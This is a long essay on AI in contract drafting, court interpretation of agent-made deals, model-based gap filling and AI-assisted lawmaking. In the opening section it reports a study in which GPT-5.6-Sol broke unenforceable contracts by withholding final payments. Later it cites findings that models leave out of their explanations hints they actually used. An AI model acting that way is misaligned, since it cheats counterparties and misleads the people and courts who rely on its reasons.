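AI agents can draft contract terms quickly, but so far they have not used this to cover more cases. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate catering contracts with one another. The researchers then calculated how each contract would fare as ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing.

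The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they left out clauses for shortfalls, such as permission to substitute another dish. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models added shortfall clauses when told to, but this barely made the contracts more complete or easier to fulfil. The contracts were already 94% complete by the researchers' measure, though, so a simple catering deal may leave too little room for improvement to test the prediction properly.

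In a separate test, the models were told to maximise their own gains while carrying out ready-made contracts that no court would enforce. As a customer, GPT-5.6-Sol broke its contract with a cooperative supplier in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once it had all the goods, a problem that more detailed terms would not have solved.

Mik argues in *Contractual Deepfakes* (2026) that language models can't write contracts suited to a particular deal, because they predict words without understanding the world. She cites a March 2025 study by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which AI tools improved lawyers' work on several litigation tasks but apparently not on drafting. The models in that study are now well over a year and a half old. She also claims that language models cannot reason, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs they have since produced.

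Two of her objections still apply to better models. AI saves time writing a contract but not reading it, and nobody can run a contract before signing it, the way a programmer can run code. A simulation like Sajja and Zimmermann's comes close to a test run, but it covers only the events somebody thought to include.

### Why contracts might become vaguer

Firms may also have reasons to avoid explicit terms. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, Hoffman considers what happens when consumers can use AI to dispute a bill or a refused claim. He mentions a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent by $6 soon after she complained about broken laundry machines. She had ChatGPT write a letter citing the city's rent rules, and the landlord repaired the machines.

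Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI is most useful for attacking explicit rules. Suppose a home insurance policy excludes leaks that last more than 14 days. A customer can ask an AI model why the exclusion doesn't apply and immediately get several reasons. If the policy instead covers only "sudden and accidental" damage, the argument depends on facts about the leak, which the insurer's inspector may know better than the customer does.

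He therefore expects consumer contracts to become vaguer about when a firm can refuse a claim, but stricter about procedure, with more deadlines and required documents. Alternatively, firms might use AI to find the weak points in their drafts and add a clause to fix each one. A commenter on Hoffman's post replied that every added term creates new chances to argue that something is ambiguous or contradictory. Adding one clause to a 1,000-clause contract creates 1,000 new pairs of clauses that might conflict.

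Hoffman is making a prediction, without data on whether wording has changed. His argument is strongest for consumer contracts, which one side writes alone. Thompson's model also predicts less complete contracts for mass consumer goods, but for a different reason, that disputes become cheaper. Two companies negotiating as equals may both prefer explicit terms, because a vague term could hurt either of them.

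### Whether contracts are getting longer

Online terms of use have become much longer. *The Fine Print Is Anything but Sticky*, by Ireland and Beelen, describes a collection of 861 versions from 50 prominent platforms. Their average length rose from 2,086 words in 1999 to 10,562 in 2025, while the language stayed about as difficult. Google's first terms, from September 1999, had fewer than 900 words.

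This growth began long before AI could draft a contract, and we can't tell from the averages whether AI has accelerated it. Platforms such as TikTok and Uber didn't exist in 1999, so some of the increase may come from a different mix of businesses. A better test would compare firms that adopted AI drafting at different times, as He and colleagues did with programmers.

The trend also varies by type of contract. As Hoffman notes in *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant*, a much larger study found that consumer contracts had stayed about the same or become more concise, while commercial contracts had become wordier and more complex. The terms of 50 large platforms may therefore not be typical of consumer contracts.

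A longer contract isn't necessarily more complete. Hoffman describes a study by David Horton of 582 contracts from large American companies that require customers or workers to take disputes to arbitration. Some require someone to pay the fees but don't identify who, and others refer to terms that nobody wrote. Hoffman suspects that much of this text was carelessly copied. AI could catch such mistakes, but it could also make copying easier.

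### What makes contracts hard to read

Studies disagree about how hard the language is to read. One study, summarised by Public Citizen, applied readability formulas to the sign-up contracts of 500 popular websites and concluded that readers need more than 14.5 years of education on average. *The Readability of Contracts* (Arbel, 2024), the larger study that Hoffman discusses, analysed 2 million contracts and found that consumer agreements scored almost the same as daily news articles.

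Arbel also found that different readability tools can give the same text scores up to 4.6 school grades apart. Their formulas use simple features such as syllables per word and words per sentence. A Jotwell review of Arbel's study notes that finding a text understandable is different from knowing what to do when the other side breaks the contract.

In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson tested comprehension directly. They first analysed about 10 million words and found that rare jargon, passive verbs and centre-embedded clauses are far more common in contracts than in ordinary English. A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause, as in "The mill shall, unless the bakery, having received notice, objects within ten days, raise the price." A plainer version is "The mill must notify the bakery before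 raising the price. The bakery then has ten days to object."

In an experiment with 108 people, even experienced readers understood and remembered less of the passages that contained these features. Centre-embedded clauses reduced recall the most. The University of Texas's *Readable Contracts Part 3* compared sentence lengths and readability scores in texts from the same research, and its results supported the researchers' conclusions.

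These results can be consistent with Arbel's. He compared the readability-formula scores of consumer agreements and news, while Martínez and colleagues measured what people understood. The studies also used different samples of contracts. Both suggest that a good readability score is weak evidence that people will understand a contract.

AI can cheaply rewrite legal prose in plain English, and lawyers might accept the result. MIT reports that in a later study by the same researchers, lawyers preferred plain English and rated plain contracts equally enforceable. But a contract written in simpler sentences can still be too long to read.

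### The duty to read

People who sign a contract are generally bound by its terms even if they haven't read them. Lawyers call this the duty to read. It follows from what Mik calls the objective theory of contract, under which courts judge people by what they said, wrote or did, not what they were thinking. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine that didn't work properly. The court held her to a small-print clause that excluded any warranty, although she had not read it.

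The rule lets each side rely on the other's signature. Without it, anyone who regretted a deal could claim not to have read the terms. The rule makes the most sense when a signer could reasonably have read the terms and asked for changes.

Consumers usually can't read all the terms they accept. At 240 words a minute, the average terms of use take 44 minutes to read. Ireland and Beelen found that platforms update their terms 1.42 times a year on average, so someone who used 20 services and read every new version in full would spend about 21 hours a year on them. Even then, they could usually only accept the terms or give up the service. The law treats consumers as having agreed to terms that almost none of them have read. Courts can refuse to enforce some grossly unfair terms, but the consumer first has to dispute them.

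AI could make the duty to read more reasonable, since a consumer's AI model can read the terms in seconds. It could also make the duty harsher. Hoffman expects courts to start assuming that consumers have AI help, which would penalise those who use a poor tool or none at all.

### When AI reads for both sides

If AI reads contracts for both sides, each could learn about a bad term before signing. This helps most when people can negotiate or choose another supplier. A small bakery could use AI to compare contracts from five flour mills, which might give the mills a reason to compete on terms as well as price. Many companies do not yet use AI this way. Law360's *AI-Powered Legal Ops Is Starting To Pay Off On Deals* reports on a Deloitte survey in which only 16% of respondents used AI to gain insights from their contracts, though 74% planned to deploy AI agents within two years.

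But making contracts easier to read with AI also removes one of the few limits on their length. A company that sends a customer a 300-page contract today risks losing the sale. If both sides expect AI to do the reading, the company can add pages with little risk, and the customer's AI can propose just as many changes. Something similar is already happening with disputes. Hoffman reports that AI now writes nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages that claims staff at the insurer Allstate send each day, while some doctors use ChatGPT to write deliberately long appeals against health insurers' refusals.

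People would then rely on summaries, but the full text would still bind them. A one-page summary of an insurance policy might explain what the policy covers but omit a requirement to report damage within 14 days. If Hoffman is right that firms will add more procedural requirements, these omissions could become especially costly. A firm could also test its contract on popular AI models and move an unwelcome term to where their summaries tend to miss it.

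AI readers also make mistakes. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on questions about confidentiality agreements. Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy was 100% on several questions but about 53% on another. These figures are rough because each question covered only two to ten contracts. But a model with a good average score could be weak on the one clause that matters to a user.

An AI adviser may also serve some clients better than others. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, a law student had ChatGPT advise fictitious clients on the same kind of commercial lease. ChatGPT recommended renegotiation less often, and suggested smaller changes, when the client was an individual rather than a company or nonprofit. The study appeared in January 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

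In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) expect larger changes if contracts name an AI model to help courts fill gaps. Both sides could run that model before signing to see how it would fill each gap. Few gaps would then remain by accident, and incompleteness might fall "perhaps precipitously". The parties might still leave some gaps on purpose. For example, one party might dislike the model's answer but keep quiet because raising the subject could end the deal.

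### Predicting disputes from the wording

Even a contract that covers the right events can fail because its words are unclear. In 1863, a Liverpool merchant agreed to sell cotton that would arrive from Bombay on a ship called *Peerless*. Two ships with that name made the voyage, and the buyer meant one while the seller meant the other. A court held that they had never made an agreement.

AI may be able to flag this kind of ambiguity before anyone signs. Free Systems' *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* examines 10,000 rules from Kalshi and Polymarket, two markets where people bet on future events. The rules determine how each bet pays out, and the researchers knew which ones had led to disputes. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 score each rule from 0 to 3 on ten possible flaws, then trained a statistical model to predict disputes from the scores.

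Given one disputed rule and one undisputed rule, the model could pick out the disputed one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. The strongest warning signs were a vague question, uncertainty about which person or thing counted, and no named source for settling the bet. Rules with the worst grade, CCC, led to disputes 3.4 times as often as rules with an A. If 1% of A-grade rules led to disputes, for example, 3.4% of CCC rules would, so even a CCC rule would probably not lead to a dispute.

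GPT-4.1 may have learned during training which bets had caused disputes, so the researchers plan to test the method on bets that are still open. The disputes may also come from events that are hard to judge, and therefore hard to write rules about, rather than from unclear wording. In that case, better wording might prevent few of them. The researchers have not yet tested whether rewriting the rules helps.

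Commercial contracts are a harder test, because they cover many duties over several years and their terms affect one another. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so a newer one might do better. A commenter on the project pointed out that lawyers could use the same method to find loopholes in signed contracts.

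## How should a court interpret a contract that no person read?

When two companies disagree about an unclear clause, a judge may have to decide what it requires. Under the objective theory of contract, the judge usually tries to enforce the deal that the companies' words and conduct expressed. If the mill offers the bakery "500 sacks" when its manager meant 50, and the bakery accepts, a court will normally hold the mill to 500.

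Perillo, in *The Origins of the Objective Theory of Contract Formation and Interpretation*, points out that contract law gives effect to people's intentions out of respect for their freedom to choose, yet the objective theory disregards intentions they kept to themselves. The theory also has an exception for cases where one side knew of the other's mistake. If the baker knew that the mill meant 50, he can't insist on 500, so courts sometimes have to find out what one side knew.

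Under the duty to read, contracts already bind people who did not read them, but a person usually chose the words. When AI agents draft and accept the terms for both sides, there may be no person who chose the words or whose knowledge of a mistake a court can examine.

### Can an AI agent agree to anything?

Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another replies that they have a deal. An observer would see an agreement, so a court that applied the objective theory literally would enforce it. In *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, Toomey considers this absurd. He doubts that the words mean anything if nobody intends to communicate anything, just as clouds that happened to spell out a sentence would not be a message. He also argues that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respect for people's choices, apply only to beings with minds.

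Toomey concludes that the objective theory is a rule of evidence. Courts look at outward signs because people may lie about what they privately meant. In *Lucy v Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed a contract over drinks to sell his farm and later claimed that he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale. On Toomey's view, the seller's private intentions mattered, but the court couldn't trust his later account of them. In *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, Cohen counts this as one of four objective theories that courts use.

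Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, accepts much of this but thinks the example leaves out the people who put the agents to work. Under a law that 49 American states have adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of its terms. According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine. Hoffman adds that a supplier may already have shipped the goods, and that companies would use agents more recklessly if "my agent did it" were a defence. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a customer a refund that the airline's policy did not allow.

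These are good reasons to hold a company to its agent's deals, but they don't settle what the deals require. Hoffman imagines a purchasing agent that makes 12,000 deals over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday, staff accept the goods without knowing about the clause. A court may decide that the company has approved the deals, including the terms nobody saw. But if the clause is ambiguous, the court can't consult the company's understanding of it, because nobody there had one. Arbel and Hoffman observe that agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another, has no method for attributing the meaning of a clause to someone who never considered it.

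One proposal is for courts to look instead at the instructions people gave their agents. This would often help only one side. If the bakery told its agent to refuse any price rise above 5%, and the mill never saw that instruction, the instruction is much like an unspoken thought. It would be better evidence if the mill had known about the limit or had given its own agent a matching instruction.

### A sale at 250 times the market price

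Courts have more experience with simpler trading software. The best-known case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the standing orders that kept trade going there. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. The existing orders ran down over the next six days.

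The exchange's software calculated from the few prices left that two customers might be unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which came from B2C2, a trading company. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed its trading software and given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin.

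Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms described a completed order as irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers were mistaken about the price. Under the ordinary rule, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a term and the other side actually knows about the mistake. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court in Singapore can also cancel a contract if the other side should have known about the mistake and acted unconscionably.

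Four of the five judges rejected this defence. The programs on both sides were deterministic, so they always gave the same output for the same input, and nobody had known that the trades would happen. The judges therefore examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the software and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

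The trial judge had found that he had not. Boonen had added the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. He had lowered it twice and had not considered a sale at that price a real possibility. The majority accepted these findings. They also held that the customers had been wrong about how reliably the exchange would work, which is not a mistake about a contract term. The trades were valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

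The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that a programmer can't know about a mistake nobody has made yet, so anyone who trades by software would escape the rule. The majority answered that it is enough if the programmer foresaw that kind of mistake and designed the software to exploit it, or learns of a mistake later and leaves the software running to profit from it.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this approach ignored the state of the market when the trades happened. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. Boonen had in effect answered that question at 6:15 the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since this would not have harmed any third party. The majority thought it artificial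 to imagine a human check that both sides had chosen to do without, and said the email showed only what Boonen thought afterwards.

The majority's test works for software in which a person has typed the price, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which can word its own terms and may answer the same request differently each time. The model's developers know nothing about the deal, and the company using it may have written only a line or two of instructions. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have a mind of their own.

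Mance's test doesn't depend on what a programmer knew, but it works only when the error is obvious. It would protect a bakery whose agent agreed to pay 250 times the market price for flour, but it would not help a judge decide whether the mill's duty to deliver "every Friday" includes public holidays.

### When the code is the contract

A year before the Quoine trades, users of the Ethereum network dealt with a similar problem without a court. Thousands of investors had put about $150 million worth of ether into the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the network. The fund's published terms gave the program's code priority over any plain-language description of it.

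In June 2016, an attacker noticed that the code paid out a withdrawal before it reduced the investor's recorded balance. The attacker repeatedly requested another payment before the balance changed, and took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million. Someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this was legitimate, because the code allowed it and the code was the contract. This argument treats the program as its own specification, which would mean it can't contain a fault.

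Most users didn't accept this. In July they adopted a change to the network's shared ledger that moved the ether to an account from which investors could recover their money. A minority continued with the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic. The rescue was possible only because the fund's code delayed the attacker's access to the ether for several weeks and enough users agreed to the change. Two companies in an ordinary dispute can't rewrite the record by popular agreement, so they need a judge willing to consider what they meant.

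### Predicting a missing term

Sometimes the contract has no clause on the disputed point, and the court has to supply one. Lawyers call this gap filling. In principle, the judge asks what the parties would have agreed to. Legal scholars have generally assumed that the rest of the contract gives little evidence of this, so judges fall back on standard rules or their own idea of good policy. Arbel and Hoffman tested this assumption by hiding a term that the parties had negotiated and asking readers to predict it.

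One of the three contracts was between a tea company and a bottle manufacturer. The researchers invented a dispute in which the tea company says it expects to need about 110,000 extra bottles, the manufacturer makes them, and the tea company refuses to take them. The hidden clause let the manufacturer charge for bottles made in response to a purchase order or a forecast. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose one of four answers about whether the tea company had to pay. The other contracts were between a rapper and a booking agency and between an injured worker and a law firm.

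| Readers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six AI models, 20 runs each | 88% |

The small difference between the lawyers and the public could be due to chance. On the bottle contract, the lawyers did worse than the public because many chose the more common arrangement, in which a customer pays only for signed orders. The models did no better than the public on that contract. All 84 model runs that answered the main question correctly got a follow-up question about the price the manufacturer could charge wrong, and 81 of them chose a price listed elsewhere in the contract.

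When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only each contract's title and the questions, the models still answered 68% correctly. General knowledge of such deals therefore seems to account for 43 of the 63 percentage points, or about two-thirds, by which the models beat random guessing with the full contract. When the researchers rewrote each contract to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. They report that the models' predictions changed with the text, but less than they should have.

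In a larger test, the models predicted hidden terms in 119 other commercial contracts, most of them filed with the US financial regulator in 2026. They were right 87% of the time. Accuracy was 98% for promissory notes, which are fairly standard promises to repay a loan, but 61% for clauses on who covers whose losses. When the hidden term matched normal commercial or legal practice, the models were right 94% of the time, compared with 60% when it didn't. These last two figures are rough because an AI model judged which terms matched normal practice.

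The overall result implies that only about one hidden term in five was unusual. If half of the missing terms in real disputes were unusual, overall accuracy would be about 77%, assuming the same accuracy rate for each kind of term. Arbel and Hoffman note that even 60% is higher than any human group scored. But people saw only the three original contracts, so the test didn't measure how well lawyers would predict the unusual terms in the other 119.

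Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it may appear. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.54. Six such models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, by the formula Kohli used for panels of AI judges.

### What the test can't settle

Before this experiment, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein had argued that no experiment could show whether an AI system interprets a contract correctly. They wrote, in a passage that Arbel and Hoffman quote, that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Masking does provide a correct answer when the question is which term these parties wrote. This largely answers the objection when both sides had agreed on a term but left it out of the document, and may also answer it when they would readily have agreed on the term if they had thought about it.

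If the mill and the bakery would have disagreed about who should bear the loss from a flood, there is no agreed answer for the court to find. Perhaps each expected the other to bear the loss and avoided the subject to save the deal. A model can predict what most mills and bakeries would agree to, but the judge still has to decide whether that is a good reason to impose the same term on these two.

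Real gaps may also be harder to fill than artificial ones, because a clause that somebody wrote can leave clues elsewhere in the contract. In the booking contract, the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show didn't take place. Under another section, a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. A term that nobody thought of leaves no such clue. On the other hand, people often leave out what seems obvious, which would make real gaps easier to fill. Arbel and Hoffman say they aren't sure which effect is stronger.

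Jonathan Choi found that models' legal judgements depend heavily on the wording of the question, the choice of model and the method of extracting its answer. Arbel and Hoffman reply that the models in their test agreed with one another more than people did. They also reanalysed Choi's results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and calculated that rewording the question changed the model's verdict at most 3% of the time in two of his five cases, 2 to 9% of the time in a third, and 28 to 52% of the time in the other two. The sensitivity to wording in those last two cases is a serious weakness, because all five came from hard-fought appeals, where a judge would most want help.

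Waldon and co-authors warn that users can word a question to get the answer they want. For example, the bottle manufacturer's lawyer might ask a model whether a customer must pay for goods made at its request, while the tea company's lawyer might ask whether a customer must pay for goods it never ordered. Masking doesn't test this risk, because the researchers had no stake in the result.

A model may also miss what a small community takes for granted. In a Florida case, an Orthodox cantor and a Miami Beach hotel disagreed about whether the hotel had to hold a second Seder, the ritual Passover meal. Orthodox and Reform Jews have different customs about the second Seder. For such one-off deals, Arbel and Hoffman would use a model only if the parties had asked for it in the contract.

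Masking a term and having a model predict it works when people negotiated the contract, because its clauses come from the same trade-offs. A high price, for example, may go with a generous warranty. If AI agents wrote the contract, a model might predict the missing term just as accurately, but the prediction would not necessarily reveal anything about what a person wanted.

### Choosing the model in advance

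Arbel and Hoffman propose that contracts include a "choice of model" clause, which would name the model to be used for filling gaps in the contract and set out how to question it. Contracts already name a dictionary or an industry's standard definitions in a similar way. The clause would stop each side from looking for a model that favours it once a dispute begins.

But before anyone signs, a company could try hundreds of versions of its standard contract on the named model and keep the one whose gaps the model fills in the company's favour. The other side would find no harsh clause to object to. It could run the same model, but it would have to think of the right situation to ask about, and a small bakery is unlikely to test as many as a large supplier. Arbel and Hoffman want severe penalties for manipulating a model's output, comparable to those for bribing an expert witness. It is less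 clear what a court should do about a company that only tested its wording, since lawyers already draft with judges in mind.

A judge might also have to find out whether a gap in the contract means that both sides accepted the model's answer or that one side disliked it and said nothing. Arbel and Hoffman would let courts examine drafting records to see which models the parties used and what the models predicted.

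Under the proposed rule, a clause that names a model without a version would include later versions, so the model's answer could change after signing. The parties could specify one version, but its provider might withdraw it. They could also name a panel of models and follow the majority. In the test on 119 contracts, the six models produced no majority in eight cases, so the clause would need a rule for ties.

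In AI and the Future of Law's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman describes a more radical idea in which two companies would sign a short, informal agreement and let a model write the detailed term whenever a dispute arose. He isn't sure this will ever happen, but if it did, there would often be no detailed contract to read before a dispute.

### Can a judge explain the answer?

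Hoffman said in the same interview that judges worry about how to explain a model's answer. A judge who relies on a dictionary can cite the page. His interviewer, Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, replied that nobody asks judges to explain why they picked one dictionary over another. That is fair, but the losing side can at least open the dictionary and argue that the definition doesn't fit.

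A model can also write out its reasons, but they may not reflect how it reached its answer. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which AI models used hints they were given but, in most settings, mentioned them in fewer than 20% of their explanations.

A reason can still be good regardless of how the model found it. If the model points to the section of the booking contract about cancellations, the judge can read that section, decide whether it supports the answer, and cite it in the judgment. The section works a little like a certificate, because it may be hard to find in a long contract but easy to check. The judge can also ask the parties to remove or reverse the section and run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

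When the model's answer comes from its general knowledge of similar deals, there is no passage to cite. The judge could say only that the model has usually been right about contracts of this kind. The losing side could dispute whether its own contract was typical, but it could not examine the reasoning that decided the case.

Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's output as evidence, not as a ruling. Whoever relies on it would have to disclose the model, its version and settings, any tools it could use, and the exact prompt. The other side could then run its own test, and the judge would weigh both and give reasons that a higher court could review. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, has used models more cautiously in two cases, to check an answer he had also reached by ordinary methods. Arbel and Hoffman object to judges filling a gap by consulting a model without telling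 the parties, because this is like commissioning an expert report that neither side can question.

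## Can governments manage rules that AI helps to write?

Unlike a contract, which people can usually refuse, a law binds them whether or not they accept it. In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance drafted by ChatGPT on replacing water meters. The councillor who proposed it did not tell his colleagues before the vote that ChatGPT had written it. The ordinance is the first enacted law that AI is known to have written.

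### Why AI might make laws more detailed

*AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) argues that AI will lead legislators to write more detailed laws that leave government agencies less room to decide how to apply them. Legislators already have reason to want this when one party controls Congress and the other the White House, because Congress may not trust the agencies that will carry out its laws. The paper cites a study of US laws enacted from 1993 to 2014, in which major laws passed under divided government were 65% more complex than similar ones passed under unified government. The study measured complexity by how exactly each law set out which agencies and officials would share power.

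In June 2024, the Supreme Court gave Congress another reason to write more explicit laws by overturning the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Congress now has to settle more questions itself or explicitly hand them to an agency.

Until recently, legislators needed staff or lobbyists to write this much detail. Suppose a legislator with one assistant wants to subsidise small bakeries. Without AI, she might write "small food businesses in need" and let a ministry decide who qualifies. With AI, she could write a table of 500 cases, sorted by town, size and product, and the ministry would only have to look up the right row. Her colleagues are unlikely to read 500 rows before voting, so they might ask an AI model what the bill does for their districts. Sanders and Schneier expect legislators to rely on AI to read laws as well as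 write them.

*AI-Generated Law*, a later essay on Schneier on Security, points out that drafting rarely delays a law. Bargaining takes much longer, so AI should affect how detailed laws are more than how quickly they pass. The essay also warns of "microlegislation", political scientist Amy McKay's term for loopholes that readers may not notice until someone benefits from them. One reader replied that opposition parties could use AI to find the loopholes. They could, but they would have to search the whole bill, whereas whoever wrote a loophole already knows where it is.

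Another reader objected that the extra detail is pointless. If AI applies a legislator's principle faithfully to 500 cases, the principle alone was enough, and if it doesn't, the table is full of mistakes. The objection is a good one when the legislator and the ministry agree on what the principle means. But if they disagree about who is "in need", the table lets the legislator impose her own answers. AI should therefore add the most detail under divided government, which the United States will have from January 2027.

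So far this is a prediction. The study Sanders and Schneier cite covers laws written long before AI could draft them, and they acknowledge that legislators often prefer to be vague and leave the hard decisions to others. One of the longest-running government projects of this kind has used AI to shorten rules.

### Ohio's cuts

In 2020, Ohio's lieutenant governor, Jon Husted, began using an AI tool called RegExplorer, made by the consulting firm Deloitte, on the state's administrative code, the rules that its agencies make. According to Axios' *Ohio uses AI to eliminate unnecessary words in state administrative code* (2024), his office said the work had removed 2.2 million of about 17.4 million words by the end of 2023. Staff used the tool to find outdated and duplicated passages, including thousands of pages of rules for lottery games that nobody had played in decades.

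People decided what to cut. At the launch, according to the small-business association NFIB, officials expected the tool to narrow the work for human analysts. A committee of ten state legislators also reviews the rules that agencies propose to add, change or remove. In March 2025 Jon Husted, by then a US senator, proposed a similar process for federal rules. His office's *Husted introduces bill leveraging AI to increase efficiency within federal code* (2025) describes a bill under which the tool would send each suspect passage to the agency that wrote it, and the agency's experts would decide whether to remove it.

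Checking an AI tool's suggestions for removing obsolete rules is easier than checking a new law, because reviewers only have to read the flagged passages, and an obsolete rule that the tool misses does little harm. Ohio has announced how many words it removed, but not what share of the suggestions staff rejected, which would be better evidence of how carefully they checked.

The word counts are also hard to compare. The Mercatus Center, a research group, counted 15.2 million words in the 2018 code, before the project began, according to the Galion Inquirer. Cutting 2.2 million words from 17.4 million also leaves 15.2 million. Either the code had grown in the meantime or the two counts used different methods, so it may have been no shorter after the cuts than in 2018.

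Ohio has since turned to cutting "regulatory restrictions". A 2022 law required 28 agencies to cut theirs by 30% by June 2025, and to remove two for each one they add. By October 2025, 26 of the agencies had met the target, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Agencies Submit Third Year Regulatory Reduction Reports* (2025). Of the other two, one missed it and one had not kept an accurate inventory of its rules. A cap on the total number of restrictions has applied since July 2025. Husted's larger figure of five million words was a goal, and in December 2024 he was still asking the legislature to approve further cuts.

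### The Emirates' plan

In April 2025, Dubai's ruler announced that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to propose changes to its laws and to issue legislation up to 70% faster. A government white paper followed in January 2026. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* describes the white paper's main idea, a "digital twin" that would hold all the country's laws and court decisions in a form computers can read. Officials could use it to find conflicts between laws, draft new ones and monitor their effects. According to the UAE Government (2026), people would make the decision at every critical point.

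The system was still in development in November 2026. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports a speech in which Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said the government hoped to release it to officials, lawmakers and legal specialists in 2027. Specialists would review the drafts it proposes. The following month, a new federal decree-law required human review of AI-generated government decisions, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

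The 70% target may be hard to combine with careful review. Suppose a law used to take ten months, including four months of review by specialists. A 70% cut would leave three months for everything, including consultation and approval. The white paper ranks clear and consistent law above faster law, but the government has set a numerical target only for speed.

Individual legislators rely on less formal checks. In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a member of Vermont's House of Representatives, where legislators have no paid staff. Priestley uses AI to research and revise bills, then has another person look at the result. Policy staff have told her they worry that a committee might accept a lobbyist's AI-written text that no lawyer has reviewed, though she knows of no case of this happening. The law professor Cary Coglianese suggests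 giving the same draft laws to trained people and to AI models, then comparing the errors they find to see what each tends to miss.

### How to measure legal complexity

The easiest thing to measure about government rules is their length. The Code of Federal Regulations, which contains US federal agencies' rules, had about 10,000 pages in 1950 and has more than 180,000 now, according to Senator Jon Husted's office. The Office of the Federal Register counted about 55,000 pages in 1970 and 102,000 in 1980. The code grew about tenfold in the 30 years to 1980 and less than twofold in the 45 years since, so most of the growth came long before AI could draft a rule.

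Another method is to count restrictions, usually by searching for words such as "must" and "shall". The Mercatus Center found 246,852 in Ohio's 2018 code. An agency can reduce this number without changing what anyone has to do. "Bakers must wear gloves. Bakers must wear hairnets" counts as two restrictions, while "Bakers must wear gloves and hairnets" counts as one. In 2025, Ohio's legislature tried to define a restriction as any part of a rule that requires or prohibits an action, but the governor vetoed the change, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission. Readability formulas measure the difficulty of individual sentences, but different tools can disagree by several school grades, as Arbel found with contracts.

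None of these methods captures how much provisions depend on one another. Take a code with four short sections:

1. A food seller must hold a licence.
2. "Food seller" does not include a home baker.
3. A home baker is someone who bakes at home and sells less than the limit in section 4.
4. The limit is $20,000 a year.

A woman who sells $15,000 of home-made bread a year has to read all four sections of the code to learn that she doesn't need a licence. If legislators later lower the limit to $10,000, perhaps because a tax law uses it too, she will be breaking section 1 even though its wording hasn't changed. A second code might have 400 sections, each setting the market day in one town. Although this code is a hundred times as long, she needs to read only the section for her town, and changes to the other sections don't affect her.

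The number of references in each section also matters. A reader who follows references for three steps reads four sections if each section refers to one other, but 40 (1 + 3 + 9 + 27) if each refers to three others and none repeat.

Shortening a code can make it harder to use. If a state replaces copied text with a reference to a national code, builders have to consult two documents instead of one. But Axios reports that repetition had made it hard to see where Ohio's building and fire codes differed from national standards. The Ohio governor's office announced that new building, mechanical and plumbing codes had cut more than 610,000 words by removing duplicate and unnecessary language.

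Researchers can count these links by treating laws as a network. Katz, Coupette and colleagues did this in *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (2020) and found that federal legislation in the United States and Germany had grown considerably in size and complexity over about 25 years. Comparing such counts for laws drafted with and without AI would be a good test of Sanders and Schneier's prediction.

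### Why laws need to be readable

People can't follow the law unless they can find out what it requires. Legislators need to know what they are enacting, or voters can't fairly hold them responsible for it. Someone challenging a government decision against them needs to know which rule the official applied. In her speech, Al Hammadi gave the example of an AI agent that processes applications for trade licences. She said applicants must be able to find out who is responsible and object to a wrong or biased decision.

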